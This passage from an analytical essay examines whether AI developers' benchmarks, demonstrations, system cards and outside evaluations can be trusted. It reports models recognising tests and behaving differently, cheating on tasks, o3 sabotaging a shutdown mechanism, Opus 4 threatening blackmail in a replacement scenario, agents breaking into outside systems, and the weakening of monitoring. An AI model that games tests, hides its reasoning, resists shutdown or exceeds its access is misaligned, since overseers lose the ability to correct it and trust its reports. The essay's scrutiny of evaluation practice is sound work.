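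LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had chosen to put in. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It said that the two identical copies differed only by ordinary statistical noise, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

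LMArena is right about the identical copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But with the same margins, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 21 points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove that excess, as LMArena says, but a company announces its score at launch, when most people are paying attention.

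Collecting more votes doesn't reveal the unpublished results. If the versions really differ, the winner is better at pleasing Arena voters, and LMArena considers helping companies find that version a useful service. But two companies with the same top score may have very different records if one entered a single model and the other entered 27. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply didn't address this point, and that hiding the other scores deprived people of a useful sign of how good each company is at building models.

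Companies can also use Arena data to prepare their models for the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain with human voters could differ. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a company that sees more of the voters' questions in advance can still prepare better for them.

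Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every submitted version's score permanently and to limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena offered to mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Readers could see from the label that a score may be partly luck, but they would need the permanent record to learn how many versions the developer had tried.

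### Showing one model and releasing another

An early example of substitution is a December 2023 video in which Google's Gemini model seemed to respond immediately to speech and moving pictures. Google acknowledged that it had prompted the model with still images and text, and had shortened the waiting times and the answers.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is more instructive, because outsiders could compare the model Meta advertised with the one it released. Anyone could download the released model, called Maverick. In a launch statement that Willison quoted, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

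LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules and tested the public version, which lost to several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

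Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and an executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. Despite its harsh headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the free model. A specialist who read the launch statement closely might have suspected this, but most readers would have taken 1417 as Maverick's score.

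LMArena could test the public version because Meta had released it for download. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, and Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that a model on the leaderboard matches the one the company sells. Huawei's evaluators in Britain had the same difficulty with network software.

In a demonstration, the settings matter as much as the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A visitor who saw Fable refuse a question about a virus would learn little about what a customer with access to Mythos could get. The developer can easily fix this by naming the exact version and settings on display, as long as people believe what it says.

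### Models that recognise a test

Even if a company shows the right model with the right settings and includes every result, customers may get different behaviour, because a model can act differently when it recognises that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It may appear in the model's written reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity.

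In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on its tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, gives the figure. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the American level. The finding came from Neo Research, which tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

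The 96 per cent figure is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects it is being tested during real work. If that rate were also 96 per cent, the suspicion wouldn't help the model tell tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests might be quite typical. A test becomes misleading when a model suspects it is being tested more often in tests than in real work, and acts on that suspicion.

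Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act on their awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic hardly estimated how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether to think better or worse of the model.

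*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. A wrong description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use most often stated wrong guesses about the test's purpose.

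This may explain a result from a smaller experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's. It comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, which peralice calls "very tentative".

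### Why an honest demonstration becomes weaker evidence

peralice's percentages show how much a demonstration can lose. Suppose visitors watch ten runs of that task and see no cheating. A model that cheats 34 per cent of the time would get through ten runs cleanly only 1.6 per cent of the time. Compared with a model that never cheats, the likelihood ratio is about 64, and a visitor who began at 50 per cent confidence that the model never cheats should move to about 98 per cent. If the model recognises the occasion and its cheating rate drops to 7 per cent, it gets through ten runs cleanly 48 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to about 2, and the visitor should stop at 67 per cent.

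The visitor sees the same ten clean runs in both cases. Nobody at the company has edited a film or swapped a model, and the runs would mislead the company's own engineers just as badly. Evaluation awareness therefore makes trust based on the display less warranted under the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, without anyone intending it.

Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack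 would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour after a bad episode is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. A visitor to a demonstration could not settle a question on which the developer and a government laboratory with access to the model disagreed.

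Evaluators often check a model's written reasoning for signs that the model suspects it is being tested, but this method is becoming less dependable. The technical report behind AISI's December announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model may not have suspected one, or may have suspected one without writing it down.

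Comparing test results with real use is a better check, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between them. But only the developer holds most of the records of real use, so outsiders would still be relying on figures the company had prepared. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

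### System cards and safety hubs

That admission appeared in a written exhibit. A system card is a long report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards, which the developer publishes with the model. Safety hubs, such as Anthropic's Transparency Hub and the Safety Evaluations Hub that OpenAI opened in May 2025, collect similar results. People can compare these documents with later events, which is hard to do with a demonstration.

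The demonstrations and test results that AI developers choose to publish contain more bad news than advertising would. The system card for Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with only a shallow connection to the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published further cases of worrying behaviour in its own tests. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company believed the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

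Anthropic has also disclosed mistakes in its own searches for incidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The disclosure is evidence of Anthropic's honesty, since the company could have kept quiet about the fourth case. The episode also shows that an honest company can publish an incomplete count,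 and that preparing to share transcripts with an outside evaluator helped correct it.

The developer usually chooses which tests a card reports, how to run them and what result would count as a failure. In one exercise reported in Mythos 5.2's card, specialists used the model to work on a set of problems, including some about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the model stayed below a fixed threshold or Anthropic raised the threshold.

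A developer can also publish a card late or not at all. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, on the grounds that it was not a "frontier" model, and that Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Goldman also reports that, within days of OpenAI opening its hub, the research firm Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Even if every score in the hub was correct, readers needed an outside test to learn this.

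OpenAI says in its hub that it replaces tests once they no longer separate good models from bad ones. That is sensible, because when every model passes a test, a pass is no evidence that a model is good. But if OpenAI removes the old test when it adds the new one, readers can no longer see whether the models improved.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored what companies disclose against an outside list. They gave 13 developers a point for each of 100 items of information, such as where the training data came from or whether the company protects whistleblowers. Published in December 2025, it was the third edition:

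| Year | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for 7, the researchers' own search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta came in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

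The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers rewrote many of the items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The earlier rise was also partly due to method, since in 2024 companies could earn points by disclosing information in the reports they submitted. But most companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new items could explain some of these losses, but some disclosure also stopped. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't disclose this in 2025.

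The index found that companies published many safety test results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from the model having seen the answers.

The index is close to the public list of undisclosed information that the research on silence recommends, but publishing it has plainly not shamed companies into disclosing what is missing. The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safely it behaves, so IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

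### When candour is punished

A company that supplies missing information may also suffer for it. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. After they prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had to choose between accepting deactivation and manipulating someone, so the result doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

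The headlines were about scheming and blackmail. Goldman reports that Anthropic also received a good deal of abuse on social media over the card's finding that the model might alert the authorities to unethical use. Some people, she writes, said the results would make users distrust the model and the company. She feared that other developers would respond by publishing less.

Her fear is reasonable. If two companies run the same test and get the same bad result, but only one publishes it, an audience that judges by headlines will prefer the one that didn't. There is less evidence that this has led companies to withhold results. The missing GPT-4.1 card and the late Gemini card both came before the Opus 4 headlines, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing embarrassing findings in September 2026. The index fell after the headlines, but its items had changed, so it is a poor measure of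 the effect.

In remarks Goldman quotes, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert told his readers that the people who need this information are a small minority who track the technology closely. They are better able than most newspaper readers to take into account that a test scenario is artificial. But a company's customers and investors also read the headlines, so the company still has a reason not to report such tests unless its rivals must report the same ones.

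## Outside testers admitted on the developer's terms

If a developer leaves a test with an embarrassing result out of its system card, an outside tester could run the same test and publish the result. But most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so the tester needs the developer's permission. The developer also decides which version the tester sees, for how long, and often what the tester may say afterwards.

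### What structured access was for

Testers usually work through structured access, which lets them use or study a model without receiving a copy. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains that the controls are meant to stop people from using a model harmfully and from removing those controls by modifying or copying it, aims that have little to do with trust.

Shevlane thought that withholding information was a poor way to control how people use a model. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the code online, and then they could do whatever they liked. OpenAI instead kept its GPT-3 models on its own servers, where it could approve users, forbid uses such as spam, watch what people typed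 and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

A developer could use these powers as effectively against a critic as against a spammer. A developer that approves users can turn down a researcher, and one that monitors queries can learn an evaluator's questions and train the model to answer them well. Some arrangements reduce the second danger. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", which should mean that it doesn't keep their queries.

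Shevlane did not want structured access to become an excuse for secrecy. He suggested that researchers could send the developer a program for analysing a model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would keep the model secret, but the researchers would have to trust that the developer had used the right model and returned all the results.

### What testers need

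In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access the research required. Many evaluations required only sending prompts and reading the answers. Other research required training the model further (fine-tuning) or inspecting and altering its internal calculations.

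Researchers also needed to know what they were testing. Eight of the 12 complained that developers' interfaces lacked basic information about the models. One published paper attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, but its author learned after publication, from several credible sources, that the model had never had that training. The explanation no longer applied, although the author had observed the behaviour correctly.

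Bucknall and Trager recommend special research interfaces that would offer fine-tuning, more information about each model, and stable versions that remain available after a newer model comes out. Stable versions would allow back-checks like those in Gujarat.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internal workings, while white-box access gives a full view and allows fine-tuning. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

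A black-box tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and has to guess which ones matter. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000. A tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the tester starts out 50 per cent confident that the model is sound, a clean result should raise that confidence to only about 52 per cent. A million prompts from customers would produce about ten failures. If access to the model's internals let the tester find the fault seven times in ten, a clean result would raise confidence from 50 to about 77 per cent.

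Black-box testers also can't examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it, so they may not know which of the two refused a request. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Access to the developer's documents lets auditors trace a problem to a decision someone made, which is closer to judging the company than to judging the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and produces concrete evidence about the system under audit. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, since Meta's Llama 4 launch showed that the tested version may not be the released one, and a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. But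 queries show what a model does, which a tester might not be able to work out from its internals. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have both queries and deeper access, so the main disagreement is over when the extra access is worth its risks.

### Levels of access, and time

Casper and colleagues also conclude that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, offer a vocabulary for describing it. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels:

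| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without refusals, and read its raw reasoning | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
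| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the code requires, and that it supports only basic assurance. They also found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

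Extra information is of little use to evaluators who have no time to read it. A developer could hand over thousands of pages of internal results on Monday, ask for a verdict by Friday, and still truthfully describe the access as extensive.

Rushed tests also tend to make a model look safer than it is, because evaluators who run out of time before finding a dangerous ability report the same thing as they would if the model lacked it. In April 2025 METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, published what it called a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's warning that the work took place "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced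 higher scores.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities behind a model's words can reveal its size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. They think developers could manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and similar precautions used in other industries.

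### How METR's terms have varied

METR has worked with several developers and usually publishes its terms, so its reports show how much those terms can differ:

| Engagement | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and one formal staff interview | Review it before publication |
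| Frontier Risk Report on four developers, May 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information | Withdraw silently, or redact its own non-public information, but not veto the report |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning and written answers | Its communications and legal team had to approve the report |
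| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, August 2026 | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The terms did not improve steadily. In May, METR said the companies had no right to approve its report and called this "a meaningful improvement over previous arrangements". A month later, it published another report that needed OpenAI's approval.

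OpenAI's published contract excerpts show how far such a right can extend. Evaluators need written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information includes the work they produce for OpenAI and even "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An evaluator bound by that clause could not reveal it without permission, so OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts itself.

In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI says it also reviews outside reports for "factual accuracy". A company could use that as grounds to contest much of an unwelcome report.

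METR was free to publish anything based only on information that had become public. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, such as its account of internal incidents. Its veto was therefore strongest over the matters outsiders were least able to check. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The evaluation also shows why outsiders sometimes have to rely on the developer's figures. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR put the time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and did not consider either figure robust. It still judged that the model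 was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's misbehaviour and told METR about it. But it said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to escape detection. It thought ruling this out would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which conventional pre-release testing does not provide.

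METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop. None of the four companies could veto this finding, but each could withdraw at any time before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal.

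If a fifth company had taken part, seen an unflattering draft and withdrawn, readers would still have seen a report on four companies. They could not have known whether the fifth had withdrawn or METR had never approached it. In Dye's model of disclosure, that doubt lets a manager with bad news keep quiet. The option to withdraw does less harm to what readers learn about the companies that stay, though an evaluator may soften a draft to keep a company from leaving.

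METR is unusually open about such pressures. It says its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and how readily it challenged redactions. A commenter under METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons may have been necessary to get four competitors into one study, but it makes the report less useful to someone deciding which of them to trust.

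METR stands by its conclusions. Its admissions are some evidence of its honesty, and they let readers adjust for the pressure it was under. The term "meta-transparency" is sometimes used for an evaluator's right to say what access it had, what it was refused and how this limits its conclusions. Without that right, readers could easily have taken the four companies' participation as submission to an audit.

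### A narrow investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In response, METR called on companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted the researchers to ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training had produced them.

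OpenAI then admitted two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, including one that OpenAI added about whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. The first exclusion removed half of what METR had said such an investigation should cover.

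On their first visit, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, extending their time on its premises from two days to six. It eventually gave them a much larger set of transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

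This is a practical answer to the problem of the 20 hand-picked records. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could check the transcripts against a second source, the message board. If OpenAI had withheld a large share of the relevant transcripts, many of the 100 messages would have had no match. The check could not reveal misconduct outside that one board and one week.

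OpenAI published its own account the same day. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account before publication and had no permission to check it. A reader who saw the two reports together could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

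Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether the investigation should be called independent. Some commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized its narrow questions and dates, and the investigators' inability to query the model behind most of the activity. One objected that OpenAI got good publicity from an "independent" report while keeping the power to redact it and to refuse access next time. Another replied that OpenAI had extended the visit when its first offer proved too small.

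Both points seem fair. METR took no payment for the work, although it used about $400,000 worth of free model access to analyse the transcripts, and its findings about the agents were quite unflattering. The terms are a bigger concern than the findings. OpenAI decided which questions an outsider could answer, and honest answers to those questions can't correct a false impression created by excluding others.

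### When permitted access produces criticism

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can still criticise that developer in public. In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

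Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and that its questions were too coarse and had framing problems. It also found that the report had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, it objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

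METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Anthropic therefore could not quietly fix its argument and let readers think it had been sound from the start.

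This is the best evidence among METR's engagements that access by permission can produce criticism as well as praise. It also makes METR's approval more informative elsewhere, because it shows that METR will reject a weak argument even when it agrees with the conclusion. If an evaluator endorsed every argument it saw, its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and readers could ignore it.

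However, criticism of an argument harms a developer less than a finding that its model is dangerous. METR accepted the developer's overall conclusion in this review, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report and in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have been right all three times, but these cases can't show what would happen if an evaluator reached the opposite conclusion shortly before a profitable release.

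Access can also expose errors before anyone publishes them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including one about the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, and anyone who reads its reasoning will be falsely reassured.

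Anthropic first answered that it had applied only a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, but a visitor who asked the same question on a tour would have left with the same confident answer.

METR had used a similar checklist in its evaluation of GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The later episode at Anthropic suggests that readers should give such answers limited weight unless the evaluator can follow them up. To follow up Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had managed only one interview by the time it published its review, and found no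 substantial inconsistencies.

METR also read the passages Anthropic removed from the public version of the sabotage report. It judged that the removals were reasonable on balance and that Anthropic had marked all of them. Outsiders normally can't tell whether a company is withholding a dangerous secret or an embarrassing one. An evaluator who has read both versions can tell them which it is, provided they trust the evaluator and the company can't edit the answer. Anthropic had the right to review METR's report before publication and asked for no changes.

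### Who gets in

Developers also invite outsiders to help with narrower tasks. Before OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss model, it asked METR and others to review how it had tested whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI's guidelines limited the scope to recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, so METR could not use the review to propose a longer programme of tests. OpenAI says that it recorded which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest, which is useful because readers can then judge the rejections for themselves.

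In another arrangement, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model that did not refuse requests. They completed surveys about how much the model would help an expert or a novice, and OpenAI reported the exercise in its system cards. The specialists could contribute knowledge that OpenAI's staff lacked, but OpenAI chose them, and the public learned their views through the company's account.

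Researchers studying a model for their own purposes can sometimes get subsidised use of it through programmes such as OpenAI's researcher access programme. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees still found large experiments expensive, and a subsidy doesn't let anyone look inside the model. But some studies may not happen without the subsidy, so the company that awards it has some influence over which studies are done.

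Critics of these arrangements say that developers act as gatekeepers. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 26 of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms studied models that the researchers or their organisations had built, compared with only one of the 18 papers by academics. The academics mostly used models that anyone could download, which were usually weaker. The sample exaggerates industry's share of all safety research because Bucknall and Trager began their search with papers from five research organisations outside universities, but that doesn't explain why academics so rarely worked with the same depth of access.

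Counting rejected applications would miss much of this gatekeeping, because researchers also drop studies without applying when they assume, rightly or wrongly, that they would never get the access they need. Seven of the 12 interviewees said that access helped determine which projects they pursued, and one described choosing other projects to avoid the limits.

Developers have also tried to influence what the law will require them to disclose. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying over the European Union's AI law in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Testing a system's outputs is often useful, but a company may also prefer such tests because they reveal less.

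Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access would concentrate power in developers' hands. He replied that releasing a model to everyone lets each person use it but gives the public no collective say over how others use it. He also argued that the less powerful wouldn't necessarily gain most from such a release, since an employee who obtains a system for monitoring workers can't use it to monitor the boss.

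That is a reasonable argument against giving everyone a copy of a dangerous model, but a much weaker one for letting the developer choose its own examiners. Shevlane himself suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, or that a separate body could host models from many developers and decide who may use them. Having a separate body choose the evaluators would resemble the central assignment of auditors in Gujarat. That body would also need power over the terms of access, because a developer that couldn't pick the evaluator could still limit it to a week of access and a short list of questions.

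### Project Glasswing

Developers can also give access to partners who are not asked to judge them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, is close to what Shevlane had in mind, because it aimed to put a dangerous tool to good use while keeping it away from people who would abuse it.

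A partner's report can be good evidence about the model. If a company says that Mythos found a serious flaw in its software, other specialists can examine the flaw and the repair, and see that the flaw was real without having to trust Anthropic.

A list of such successes is harder to interpret. If one partner reports 50 serious flaws, readers also need to know how much software the model searched, how many false alarms staff had to sort through, and how many of the 50 an older model or an ordinary security team would have found with the same effort. Partners have little reason to publish those figures, and some reason to stay on good terms with the company that decides who gets the next model.

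Even with those figures, readers would learn little about how trustworthy Anthropic is. A partner searching its own code for weaknesses would not normally learn how Anthropic chose the other partners, how well it guarded the model or whether it turned away an organisation that might have published awkward results.

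## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer with some of an employee's access. Such an evaluator should learn more about how the company runs than a partner in Project Glasswing would, because they can come across a document that nobody thought to send, or ask an engineer why a test needed a second attempt. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but on quite different terms.

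### Two promises and an accord

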